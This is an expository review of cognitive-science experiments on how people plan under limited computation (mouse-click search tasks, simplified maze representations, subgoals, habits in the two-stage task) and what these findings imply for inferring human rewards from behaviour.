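Now suppose the first route is worth 10 points and the second has two unexamined nodes of the same kind. One look can raise the second route's expected value to at most 10, which only ties with the first, so a planner who considers only the next look would see no benefit in it. But finding +10 or +5 can make the other node worth examining too, and when the planner allows for this, starting to look is worthwhile whenever λ is below about 0.83. The optimal strategy has to take into account whole sequences of computations, and finding it takes a great deal of computing even for small tasks.

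### Making planning visible

Callaway and colleagues tracked people's planning by recording which locations they inspected with a mouse. On each trial, participants chose a three-move route for a cartoon spider through a web of 16 hidden rewards, each a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a location revealed its reward, but participants then had to wait three seconds before clicking again, a delay that represented the cost of thinking. In the first two experiments, they could click only on locations next to the starting point or next to one they had already revealed. The web offered eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible click sequences, so clicks reveal far more about a person's strategy than moves do.

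The researchers compared the optimal strategy with 48 heuristic models, each based on one of three search orders. Breadth-first search examines every possible first step before any second step. Depth-first search follows one route to its end before starting another, and best-first search always extends the route that currently looks most promising. Each order came with every combination of four ways to save effort:

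- stopping once a route is good enough
- stopping once the best route is far enough ahead of the next best
- pruning routes that look bad
- never looking beyond a certain depth.

Callaway and colleagues also included a planner that considers only the next look. They fitted each model to part of each person's data and scored it on the rest.

In the first experiment, 95 people played 25 rounds each. On average they earned 0.92 points per round less than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. Of their clicks, 81.5 percent were on a route that was among the most promising at that moment, compared with 51.7 percent for random clicking. For the optimal strategy, this share ranges from 74.6 to 100 percent and is lower when clicks cost less. Similarly, people who clicked more made a smaller share of their clicks on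 the most promising routes.

The optimal model predicted people's clicks best overall, but the results for individuals were close. The optimal model was best for 45 people, a best-first heuristic was best for 41, and some other model was best for nine. Best-first search is nearly optimal in this web, so the experiment could not show whether people had adapted to the task or always search that way.

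The second experiment distinguished between these possibilities by varying where the large gains and losses lay. Its 298 participants each had four separate routes of five steps. When the large gains and losses were all on the first step, the optimal strategy resembled breadth-first search. When they were on the last step, it resembled depth-first search, and when they could be anywhere, it resembled best-first search. In each environment, the search order that performed best also predicted people's clicks best. People who faced large rewards at the end clicked past small losses to reach them. This is compatible with the reflexive pruning that Huys and colleagues found after large losses, because the small losses here were only one point.

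In the third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere from the start. When the largest rewards lay at the end of each route, the optimal strategy was to examine the final locations first and work backwards, and most people did start at the end. The fourth experiment used a map instead of the web. Acting as travel agents, 93 people looked for a cheap route across an island with eleven cities, typing a city's name to see its hotel price.

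The optimal model predicted clicks better than every combination of heuristics in seven of the eight environments. Part of this lead may come from its stopping rule, which considers the full range of possible rewards, whereas the heuristics used only averages. The heuristics predicted clicks much better when Callaway and colleagues gave them the same information, but the optimal model still did best in six environments.

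### Where people departed from the best strategy

The optimal model needed some noise to match human behaviour. It gave each person a fitted cost of looking, a small chance of clicking at random, and separate β values for deciding where to look and when to stop. The resulting model applies noisy rationality to thoughts instead of moves.

This difference matters for learning rewards. In an earlier version of the task, reported in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, 2018), people lost one point per click. In 98.6 percent of rounds, they made the best moves given what they had uncovered, but their average score was only about 70 percent of the optimal planner's. Nearly all the loss came from looking in the wrong places or for the wrong length of time. An IRL algorithm given only the moves, and designed on the assumption that people knew all the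 rewards, would attribute the same loss to noisy choice.

Some of the wrong look-ups followed a pattern. When rewards were spread evenly and people could click anywhere, starting with a first step was no better than starting with a second under the optimal strategy, but people strongly preferred the first. There, 92.4 percent of their clicks went to a location whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5 percent for the optimal model. This bias towards searching forwards barely reduced their performance, because a strictly forward strategy does almost as well in that environment. On the island map, the bias was so strong that the optimal model predicted people's behaviour less well than breadth-first search did until the researchers added the bias to the model. People did break the forward order on 7.2 percent of their look-ups, mostly when this was more useful. Callaway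 and colleagues suggest that it is easier to imagine what an action will lead to than to work out which action would lead to a given result.

People also misjudged when to stop planning. The optimal planner stops mainly because one route looks much better than the next best. In the first experiment, this gap influenced people's decisions to stop only about a third as strongly as it did the optimal planner's. They responded to the best route's own value almost as strongly as they should have.

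In the 2018 experiment, about 45 percent of people's decisions about what to examine next, or whether to stop, were not the best available, but people still achieved 86.8 percent of the highest possible value of computation on average. Of these errors, 28.3 percent were stopping too early, 6.3 percent were stopping too late, and the rest were clicking on the wrong location. Individuals achieved between 0 and 98.5 percent of the best possible value, so a single strategy would describe some people well and others hardly at all.

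These results come from favourable conditions. Rewards stayed on the screen after being revealed, so participants did not have to remember them. Participants also knew how the rewards were distributed, practised beforehand and got immediate feedback. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that making people plan with a mouse may change how they plan, and that people may do less well in more complex settings. Their tasks also had no chance events after a person chose a route.

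### When plans may fail

Chance makes planning less worthwhile, because an unexpected event can waste the effort put into a plan. *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people allow for this. Its 74 participants collected points by moving between planets, one or two at a time. Some moves were uncertain, leading to the most likely destination half the time and to each of two others a quarter of the time. The researchers varied how much replanning an unlikely result would cause by changing the position of the uncertain planet.

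Sass and colleagues found that people planned less deeply at first when replanning would take more effort. This fits with people considering the effort of planning over the whole task. If half of all plans that pass through the uncertain planet will need redoing, it makes sense to leave some of the planning until the result is known.

People also saved effort by ignoring unlikely destinations. The related study *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025) found the same for outcomes with probabilities of 5 or 25 percent. Suppose a move earns 20 points at its most likely destination and loses 40 at any other. It loses 10 points on average, but someone who considers only the most likely destination values it at +20 and will choose it every time.

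A model with this shortcut fitted people's choices somewhat better than full planning did. The average difference in the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters, was 5.86, below the threshold for "strong" evidence on the scale the researchers used. The researchers inferred planning depth, up to a maximum of three steps, from people's choices, so the depth result depends on the model being roughly right.

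Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) also measured thinking time in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*. In three experiments with 100 people each, participants moved left or right down a tree of treasure chests labelled with values from 1 to 9. One experiment replaced some chests with mystery chests whose labels meant nothing, another kept changing the values of chests further down, and the third sometimes reversed participants' moves. As the game became more random, people spent less time on their first choice. According to the fitted trends, this time fell by 37 to 47 percent from the most predictable condition to the least.

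The models that best fitted people's choices searched to a limited depth and ignored the randomness. They had a separate β for each level of randomness, and β fell as randomness rose. Part of that fall could occur without any reduction in effort. If three quarters of the chests are mystery chests, a four-point difference between labels is worth only one point on average. If a person allowed for this correctly and had a constant β, a model that assumes every label is accurate would estimate a β only a quarter as large. The shorter thinking times are better evidence that people made less effort. Allowing correctly for the randomness also can't explain why people's choices still followed the labels when every label was meaningless.

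### Softmax as the result of an information cost

Lei and colleagues interpret β as an information budget, an idea that economists know from the theory of rational inattention. It leads to a derivation of the softmax rule. Suppose a person has a default policy D(a), which gives the probability of each action when they pay no attention to the present situation. Departing from the default takes attention. The derivation measures this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a)), which is zero when the person follows the default exactly and grows as their choice probabilities P move away from it. If each unit of divergence costs 1/β points, the person should choose P to maximise

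Σ P(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a))

To find the maximum, define

P\*(a) = D(a) exp(βQ(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ D(b) exp(βQ(b))

Solving this for Q(a) and substituting it into the objective gives

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/P\*(a))

The first term doesn't depend on P. The sum in the second term is another divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when P equals P\*. The best policy is therefore P\*, which multiplies the default probability of each action by the exponential of its value. If all actions have the same default probability, D cancels, leaving ordinary softmax. A high β then means that paying attention takes the person little effort.

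This justifies noisy rationality provided that the person has no prior leaning towards any action and attention costs the same in every situation. The person must also know Q already, because the objective includes a cost for acting on the values but none for working them out. People in the mouse-clicking task, by contrast, acted almost perfectly on what they knew and saved effort by finding out less. The derivation therefore suits a hurried driver on a familiar road better than a driver planning a route through an unfamiliar city.

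The match with standard softmax is also inexact when one choice leads to another. Later choices require attention too, so the value of reaching a state is (1/β) ln Z instead of the value of its best action. With β = 1 and an even default, a state that offers actions worth 10 and 0 is worth about 9.3. A person who weighs the effort of attention will slightly avoid situations that call for a careful choice, which standard softmax leaves out. The derivation also doesn't imply that errors are independent, because it determines how often a person takes each action but not in what order.

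When the default is uneven, the same formula predicts habits. For example, a person choosing among the earlier three actions, worth 10, 9 and 5, might have a default of taking the worst one 98 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time. The table shows how often the formula predicts they will take the worst action.

| β | Even default | Habit of taking the worst action |
|---|---|---|
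| 0 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |

When attention takes a lot of effort, people fall back on their default, acting at random if it is even and repeating a habit if they have one. A learner that wrongly assumed an even default would treat the habit as evidence of a preference. At β = 1, it would overestimate the worst action's value relative to the others by ln 98, or about 4.6 points, and rank it above the action worth 9. At β = 0.5, the error would double and the worst action would appear to be the best of the three.

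Varying how much effort attention takes can help separate habits from preferences. If time pressure lowers β without changing the values, an action that a person takes more often under pressure is more likely to reflect habit than reward. Lei and colleagues left default policies out of their models, so the drop in β they found doesn't show what people fall back on when they stop attending.

### Can a cost function explain anything?

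A researcher who can choose any cost function can make any behaviour look optimal by setting the cost of the observed strategy to zero and the cost of every other strategy very high. IRL has the same weakness, since a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. The final step of resource-rational analysis seems to allow this abuse, because the researcher revises the costs when a prediction fails.

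Commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's article raised several versions of this objection. Some complained that the approach sets no limits on what counts as a constraint, so explanations of different mental abilities may have nothing in common. Others pointed out that when people give too little weight to stated probabilities, a researcher can describe them as deciding optimally with distorted probabilities or as deciding badly with more accurate ones. They wanted models specified in advance, with no free parameters.

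Lieder and Griffiths allow that people may fall short. Once researchers have made reasonable attempts to base the constraints on evidence, they may end the analysis even if people still differ substantially from its predictions. In an example from the article, people judging which way a set of dots is moving collect more information before answering than would maximise their rate of reward. Lieder and Griffiths's response to the commentaries describes resource-rational analysis as a methodological advance that helps explain how people think and why they differ. On this view, a failed prediction is evidence against a particular model and its assumed costs but can't refute the method.

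Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds resource-rationality convincing as a method but rejects it as a standard of how people ought to think. A reward learner can do without such a standard, because it has to predict what people do, but it does need a cost function that still predicts their behaviour when the task changes.

The 2022 experiments do fairly well by that test. Apart from its noise parameters, the optimal model had a single cost parameter for each person, and changing that number could not have produced every search order in every environment. Callaway and colleagues also tested the model on rounds they had not used to fit it. The heuristic models mostly predicted people's behaviour less well, even though several had more parameters.

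The forward bias is more vulnerable to the objection. Callaway and colleagues added it after finding that people departed from the optimal strategy, and they attribute it to a further mental cost that they did not measure separately. The bias also improved predictions in the travel task, which looked quite different, but they fitted its strength anew for each person. This is better evidence that the bias exists than that their explanation is right.

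The optimal strategy can also depend heavily on which constraint a researcher assumes, so the claim that people use their resources well predicts very little until those resources are specified. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, analysed a planner with a fixed number of looks that must allocate them all before seeing any result. In general, this planner does best by following a few branches a long way. Spreading the looks widely is better only when good outcomes are rare and looks are few, and then only slightly. In Callaway and colleagues' tasks, the planner saw each result before choosing the next look, which favoured best-first search when rewards were spread evenly.

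Researchers have tried to measure the costs directly. *Measuring the costs of planning* (2020) applies Bayesian IRL to people's clicks to estimate how much effort planning takes each person. It proposes that people may neglect distant consequences because looking further ahead takes increasing effort. Felso developed this approach in a doctoral dissertation and found that a cost function with several parameters, including one for looking further ahead, explained people's planning better than simpler models.

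Both projects could estimate thinking costs because the experimenters set the rewards and could see everything people looked at. A reward learner usually has neither advantage, so it can't easily distinguish a person who finds it tiring to look far ahead from one who cares little about distant rewards. Displaying the distant rewards would help, because only the person who finds looking ahead tiring should then choose differently.

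## How people simplify a task before planning it

Most of the shortcuts described so far limit how far or how widely people search. People can also search thoroughly and go wrong because they have left something out of their mental model of the task. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* gives the example of a driver who overtakes while thinking only about the car they are passing. The driver's plan may be perfect for a road with only those two cars but lead to a crash with a third.

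Psychologists use the term "construal" for the simplified version of a task that a person uses to plan. In the Bellman equation, a construal replaces the real transition probabilities with simpler ones. The person then works out Q-values that are correct for the simpler task but may be wrong for the real one.

### Choosing what to leave out

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, propose that people leave things out sensibly. Their theory, value-guided construal, divides a task into separate causes and effects, such as a wall that stops anyone who walks into it. A construal c is a subset of these, and the person plans as if nothing else existed. Its value is

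V(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the best plan under the construal, U(π_c) is the reward that this plan would earn in the real task, and |c| is the number of causes and effects it includes. Because U is the real reward, a plan that works only in the person's head scores badly.

Suppose a person in a maze loses 1 point for each step. The direct route to the goal takes 8 steps and a longer route takes 12. Obstacle A blocks the direct route halfway along. Obstacle B is next to the longer route but doesn't block it, and obstacle C is in a far corner. If the person leaves A out of their simplified maze, they plan to take the direct route. In the model, they then push against A forever, which loses them 100 points in total with a discount factor of 0.99. The table ignores discounting for plans that reach the goal.

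| Obstacles represented | Reward from the plan | Number represented | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| B | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A | −12 | 1 | −13 |
| A and B | −12 | 2 | −14 |
| A, B and C | −12 | 3 | −15 |

The best construal contains only A, which the person never goes near, and leaves out B, which they walk right past. Ho and colleagues turn these values into predictions with a second softmax, over construals. The setting they chose before collecting data corresponds to a β of 10, so a construal worth one point more than another is about 22,000 times as likely. The predicted awareness of an obstacle is the total probability of the construals that include it.

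The person in this example ignores two of the three obstacles and still takes the best route. But simplifying can reduce reward. Suppose a path through two gaps in A would save one step. The saved step adds 1 point, but representing both gaps subtracts 2, so the value falls from −13 to −14 and the person takes the longer route every time.

### What people notice in a maze

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had the same central walls and seven other obstacles that changed from one maze to the next. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to give higher ratings to the obstacles that the theory predicted they would represent.

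People might simply notice whatever they walk past. Ho and colleagues compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the path and how often two standard search algorithms ran into it. They removed each predictor in turn from a model that combined them all, and measured how much this worsened the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. In the first experiment, removing distance from the path worsened the score by 1,080 points, and removing value-guided construal worsened it by 499.

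They therefore designed four mazes in which, as in the example, some important obstacles lay far from the best path. The obstacles disappeared once participants took their first step, which forced them to plan in advance. After each maze, 78 participants saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. Removing value-guided construal from the model now worsened the fit by 112 points, while removing the distance to the path worsened it by 6. The theory also predicted how confident people were in their answers.

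Two control experiments tested whether merely looking or walking could explain these memories. In one, people saw the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. In the other, people followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. Value-guided construal still helped predict the planners' memories after Ho and colleagues controlled for what these two groups remembered.

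Another version hid the obstacles until participants moved the mouse over them, much as Callaway and colleagues hid the rewards in their planning task. The theory predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they looked at them. It was the most useful of the predictors on these measures in both sets of mazes.

### Adding objects while planning

Finding the best construal can take more work than it saves. For a maze with seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues' program lists all 128 subsets of the obstacles, makes a plan for each subset and tests every plan in the full maze. Planning once with all seven obstacles would be much quicker. Ho and colleagues say their calculation shows which construal is best and does not describe the steps people go through.

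*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way of simplifying a task that a person could manage. Its simulated planner starts with an almost empty maze and simulates walking towards the goal. At each step it checks the real maze for an obstacle in the way. If it finds one, it adds the obstacle to its simplified maze and plans again from there. It also gradually forgets obstacles it has not needed for a while.

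Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data. The two models predicted memory about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for the just-in-time model and 0.93 for value-guided construal. The just-in-time model was clearly better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two sets of mazes, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

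A new experiment separated the theories more clearly. Participants predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through an array of obstacles. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball but didn't affect which bucket it landed in. Value-guided construal implies that people should leave these out, but people remembered them well. They had poorer memories of obstacles that the ball might miss but that would send it to a different bucket if it hit them. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated at 0.84 with people's memories, and value-guided construal's correlated at −0.65.

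This is strong evidence against value-guided construal as a general account of what people represent. It is less decisive for planning, because participants were predicting where a ball would go and had no actions to choose. In the mazes, both models fit the finding that people plan with only some of the obstacles, and the models often agree on which ones. They differ when two routes look equally good at first and an obstacle closes one of them. Value-guided construal always includes that obstacle, while the just-in-time model includes it only if the planner happens to imagine the blocked route. If the just-in-time model is right, a reward learner can't work out from the task alone what a person has overlooked.

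### Attention spreads to neighbouring objects

An object's position also affects whether people represent it. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' experiments and found that people who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its two nearest neighbours too, and were less likely to be aware of the obstacles furthest from it. Value-guided construal doesn't predict this pattern, which remained after the researchers accounted for the theory's predictions.

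In a new experiment, 35 people had six seconds to plan a route through each maze while looking at its centre. In half of the mazes, the important obstacles were mostly on the left or mostly on the right. People's awareness of the obstacles matched the predictions of value-guided construal better in these mazes than in those with important obstacles on both sides. Earlier research showed that people can direct their attention to one half of what they see, which may explain why they found one-sided mazes easier to simplify.

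To capture the effect of location, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues averaged each obstacle's predicted awareness with that of any neighbours within three squares. This lowers the predicted awareness of an important obstacle surrounded by unimportant ones and raises that of an unimportant obstacle next to an important one. This "spotlight" model fitted people's reports better than the original model in all three datasets. In the new experiment, the improvement came only from the mazes with important obstacles on both sides.

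Some people also consistently attended more to one side of the maze, even when the important obstacles were on both sides. People who did this more in one kind of maze also did it more in the other (a correlation of 0.88), so a single model of what people notice would fit some of them badly. In three of the one-sided mazes, people on average attended to the wrong side.

These experiments provide little evidence that overlooking things made people choose worse routes, because almost everyone did well. In 95 percent of the mazes, participants reached the goal within 20 seconds and took at most nine moves more than necessary. They were also faster on trials where their awareness departed further from value-guided construal. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other features of the mazes, such as having the important obstacles on one side, affected both awareness and speed.

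### Simplifications that persist

Tasks that change provide clearer evidence that people leave out details they need. In the 1940s, Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People often missed this because they thought of the box only as a container, an error known as functional fixedness. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Mark Ho points out that everyone accepts the solution when they hear it. They already knew that a box can be tacked to a wall.

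Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, attribute such errors to the mental effort of representing details, as in value-guided construal, and of switching from one construal to another. They tested this in two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, who found their way through mazes made of notched blocks. At first the notches were of little use, so people could treat each block as solid. In later mazes, the notches offered shortcuts.

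According to the slides for Ho's lecture *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, participants completed twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes. People who had learned to ignore the notches often kept walking around the blocks even when using a notch would have saved steps. A model that included both costs explained people's good choices, mistakes and reaction times.

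Suppose the notches save three steps in each test maze, representing them costs 2 points per maze, and switching to the new construal costs 5 points once. Over eight mazes, switching gains

8 × (3 − 2) − 5 = 3 points

A person who considers only the current maze compares a gain of 1 point with a loss of 5, so they never switch and take the longer route eight times in a row. If each maze has just these two routes, full-horizon softmax with β = 1 gives the longer route a probability of about 5 percent, and a run of eight about 3 in 100 billion.

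A simple habit of walking around blocks would produce similar routes. But the reaction times give some support to the construal explanation, because the model's penalty for complexity helped predict how long people took. A habit that bypasses planning would not obviously explain this.

### Dividing a task into subgoals

People can also make a task easier by planning it in parts. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, describe a person who wants to walk from work to the post office and has rarely made the trip. The person might first head for a café they visit every morning, because the way from there is easier to plan. Each part of such a trip has the value

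−(number of steps) − (time spent planning)

and the planner chooses the subgoals that give the highest total. People use the same subgoals for many trips, so a set of subgoals is good if it gives high totals on average across all the trips they might make in that area.

Suppose a person plans a walk from work to the post office by examining every sequence of steps, with two options at each step. The direct route takes eight steps, so they must examine 2⁸ = 256 sequences. Going via a café five steps from each place takes ten steps, but they can plan the two halves separately and examine only 2⁵ + 2⁵ = 64 sequences. If they lose 1 point per step and 0.05 points per sequence examined, they lose 8 + 12.8 = 20.8 points on the direct route and 10 + 3.2 = 13.2 via the café. They therefore go past the café every time, and a reward learner that assumes planning takes no effort might conclude that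 they value visiting it.

The best subgoals depend on how a person searches. Correa and colleagues show that a subgoal at the midpoint of a route saves work for two systematic search methods but adds work for a planner that tries steps at random, because such a planner may reach the goal without passing through the subgoal.

Correa and colleagues calculated the best subgoals for 11,117 small networks of linked places, then tested 806 people on a random sample of 30 of these networks. They compared their theory, which is based on how much computation planning takes, with two others that also derive subgoals from general principles. One assumes that people divide a task so that they can describe good routes as briefly as possible. The other assumes that people try to identify which places belong to the same region. Correa and colleagues' theory fit people's responses best.

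A simple rule that picks the places on the largest number of shortest paths, a property called betweenness centrality, did even better. Suppose a bridge joins two neighbourhoods of three places each, and places in the same neighbourhood are directly linked. Of the 15 pairs of places, 9 are on opposite sides, so the bridge lies on the shortest path for 60 percent of pairs and makes a good subgoal. Correa and colleagues found that this rule approximates the best choice under their theory, so people could choose good subgoals without estimating how long any plan would take to make.

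Subgoals also change how hard a long trip is to plan. *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* measures a plan's complexity both by the number of stations left and by the number of line changes left. A ten-station trip with one change scores ten on the first measure and one on the second. Similarly, a London taxi driver in *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding* (2008) described an initial plan of two turns and two long streets for reaching the Old Bailey, though drivers may leave out steps they take without thinking. The noisy-rationality models that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to Pittsburgh drivers instead treat every road segment as a separate choice.

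Simplified planning can also produce fixed preferences between routes. *Spatial decision dynamics during wayfinding* lists earlier findings that people tend to choose routes with fewer decision points, routes that start with a long straight stretch, and routes that head south instead of north. Suppose a northern and a southern route take the same time. If a reward learner assumes that people care only about time, softmax predicts an even split whatever β is. The learner could explain why people choose the southern route more often only by adding a preference for the south.

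### How these errors differ from noise

Suppose the person in the first example maze overlooks obstacle A. They set off along the direct route without hesitation, because it is four steps shorter on their mental map. In the real maze, this first step is a mistake, and as in the lattice game, no value of β makes full-horizon softmax favour it.

Whether the person repeats the mistake probably depends on the feedback they get. Someone who walks into an obstacle has a reason to include it the next time they plan. But someone who walks past a notch that would have saved them three steps may keep overlooking it, because they get no sign that they missed it.

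Drawing attention to the notch could remove the error at once, even though the person wants the same thing as before and chooses just as carefully. A softmax model could represent this only as a rise in β, which would also predict fewer mistakes in parts of the maze where nothing had been pointed out. The maze studies support this idea indirectly. When the important obstacles were on one side, participants in da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' study moved faster and stayed closer to the best path. A direct test would be to point out an overlooked object and check whether people change their route.

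Such a test would be more informative than watching where people look. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues confirmed with an eye tracker that participants mostly looked at the centre of the maze. The participants were still much more aware of some obstacles than others, and their gaze would not have shown which ones. It is easier to observe which obstacles people uncover with a mouse, but a person may uncover an obstacle, decide that it doesn't matter and plan without it.

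Memory tests have a different weakness because they come after planning. A person may remember an obstacle because they needed it for their plan, or because it blocked a route they briefly imagined and then rejected. Ho and colleagues' control groups can't separate these possibilities, since neither had to imagine any routes.

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter sets the goal, so it can be unclear whether a person who walks past a shop failed to notice it or had no interest in going in. Measuring attention may not settle this, because people also pay less attention to things they don't care about.

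## Habits, mistaken beliefs, impatience and learning

A person can notice every obstacle in a maze and still take the same wrong turn each day. They may do it out of habit, because of a false belief about the maze, because something enjoyable lies that way, or because they are still learning the route. These errors depend on the person's past or on how close a reward is, so they tend to recur, whereas noisy rationality assumes that errors are independent.

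### Repeating what paid off

Psychologists distinguish two ways of valuing an action. Under model-based control, a person uses a mental model of the task to work out where the action leads, as in tree search. Under model-free control, the person relies on a stored value that reflects how well the action has turned out before. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) sets out the usual model-free learning rule. In the simplest case, where only the final reward matters, it comes down to

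Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

where r is the reward that followed action a, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. How the action led to the reward plays no part in the calculation.

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that separates the two kinds of control. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials, starting each trial with a choice between two symbols. One symbol led to screen A 70 percent of the time and to screen B otherwise, and the other symbol reversed these probabilities. Each screen offered two more options, which paid out with probabilities that drifted slowly over the session.

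As in Keramati and colleagues' three-stage task, the informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose a player estimates that each of the four options on the second screens wins half the time, and α is 0.5. The player picks the left symbol, which usually leads to blue, but lands on pink and wins. A model-free player raises the value of the left symbol from 0.5 to 0.75. A model-based player instead raises the value of the winning pink option to 0.75, which makes the left symbol worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and the right symbol 0.675. The model-free player therefore stays with the left symbol, and the model-based player switches to the right.

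Daw and colleagues found signs of both. A reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect was smaller after an unusual transition. The best-fitting model combined the two kinds of value, with a median weight of 39 percent on the model-based one. With that weight, the left symbol in the example is worth 0.68 and the right one 0.57, so the typical player would stay. The effect of reward was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 people, and the model-based pattern was positive in 10.

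In recorded behaviour, model-free control appears as a run of poor choices after a lucky win. A softmax rule based on the current payoffs cannot predict such a run, because it does not depend on the outcome of the last trial. A reward learner given only the choices between symbols might infer that the player likes the left symbol.

### Habit or misunderstanding?

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much of this apparent habit is confusion. When they gave people more detailed instructions, choices became mostly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. An earlier poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), reports results from two versions of the task, with 45 participants in total, that used a story about magic carpets or spaceships to explain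 unusual transitions. The median model-based weights were 0.76 and 0.79, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people.

The researchers reached this explanation by accident. In an online article, also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that one of their earlier tasks had produced negative effects of reward, which neither kind of control could explain. After concluding that participants had misunderstood the task, they rewrote the instructions.

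Their simulations show how a misunderstanding can look like a habit. One simulated player was purely model-based but learned quickly after a usual transition (a rate of 0.8) and slowly after an unusual one (0.2). Starting from the same values as before, a win after a usual transition puts the chosen symbol ahead by 0.16, whereas a win after an unusual transition puts the other symbol ahead by only 0.04. On average across the two transitions, winning makes the player more likely to choose the same symbol again, which the standard analysis reads as model-free control. The reverse mistake is also possible, because small changes to the design can make a purely model-free player look model-based (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*).

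Later experiments support part of the argument. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave people a simpler version of the task and told them nothing about its structure. In the first session of 300 trials, the 67 healthy volunteers behaved as if model-free. By the third session, only 10 showed model-based control. Explaining the structure before the fourth session strongly increased model-based control. But three models of a planner with false beliefs fitted the uninstructed choices worse than the standard models did, which counts against confusion as the whole explanation.

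The volunteers had also learned to prepare for the likely screen before they used that knowledge to choose. Even in the first session, they pressed the second key after 399 milliseconds when the usual screen appeared and after 514 milliseconds when the other one did.

In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the experiment with the improved instructions. Model-based control again became stronger, but rewards still made people repeat their first choice. This effect grew when the task made it easier to link a symbol to a particular response, as expected of a habit. Even so, the fitted weight is a poor measure of how habitual a person is. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) reports that people with greater working memory capacity showed more model-based control (correlation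 0.41).

These studies show that past rewards bias people's choices in a short sequential task. How much of the bias is habit depends on how well people understand the task. The uninstructed volunteers are probably the better guide for reward learning, since a demonstrator outside the laboratory seldom gets a story explaining how the task works. But the volunteers had only a day to learn the task, far less time than a commuter who has had years to learn the roads.

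### Repeating what one did before

People also repeat actions that did not pay. Psychologists call this perseveration. Daw and colleagues found an overall tendency to stay with the same symbol whatever the last trial had brought, and Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' models fitted better when they included one. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* (2024) describes a model in which each action has a habit strength H, starting at 0.5. After every choice,

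H(chosen) ← H + α(1 − H) and H(other) ← H + α(0 − H)

and a softmax over H gives the next choice. The formula contains no reward. With α = 0.2, ten repetitions bring the two strengths to about 0.95 and 0.05. If β in this softmax is 5, the odds of an eleventh repetition are 87 to 1. A reward learner that assumed standard softmax with β = 1 would read those odds as a lead of 4.5 points.

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) found evidence for such a process in seven datasets covering 594 people. In most of the datasets, participants learned by trial and error which of three actions was correct for each of several pictures. People avoided their earlier mistakes when they had only a few pictures to remember, but mostly seemed to ignore those mistakes when they had six. Late in learning with six pictures, people in two of the datasets tended to repeat whichever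 wrong answer they had given more often before.

The model that fitted best combined a fast, limited working memory with a slow process that strengthens whatever action the person takes, right or wrong. The slow process learns nothing useful on its own, but working memory steers early choices towards correct answers, so the slow process comes to repeat mostly correct actions. Each picture in these tasks called for a single action, so the experiments show how a repeated error can arise but not how often this happens in longer sequences.

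A habit can also save effort. In the information-cost derivation of softmax, a person pays for departing from a default policy D(a), and the derivation leaves open where the default comes from. If one default has to serve in every situation, the cheapest is the person's own average behaviour, P(a) = Σ P(s)P(a|s), where P(s) is how often situation s occurs. For any other default, the average cost is higher by an amount proportional to the divergence between P(a) and D(a). The best policy is then

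P(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(βQ(s,a))

so an action that is usually right becomes more likely even where it is wrong.

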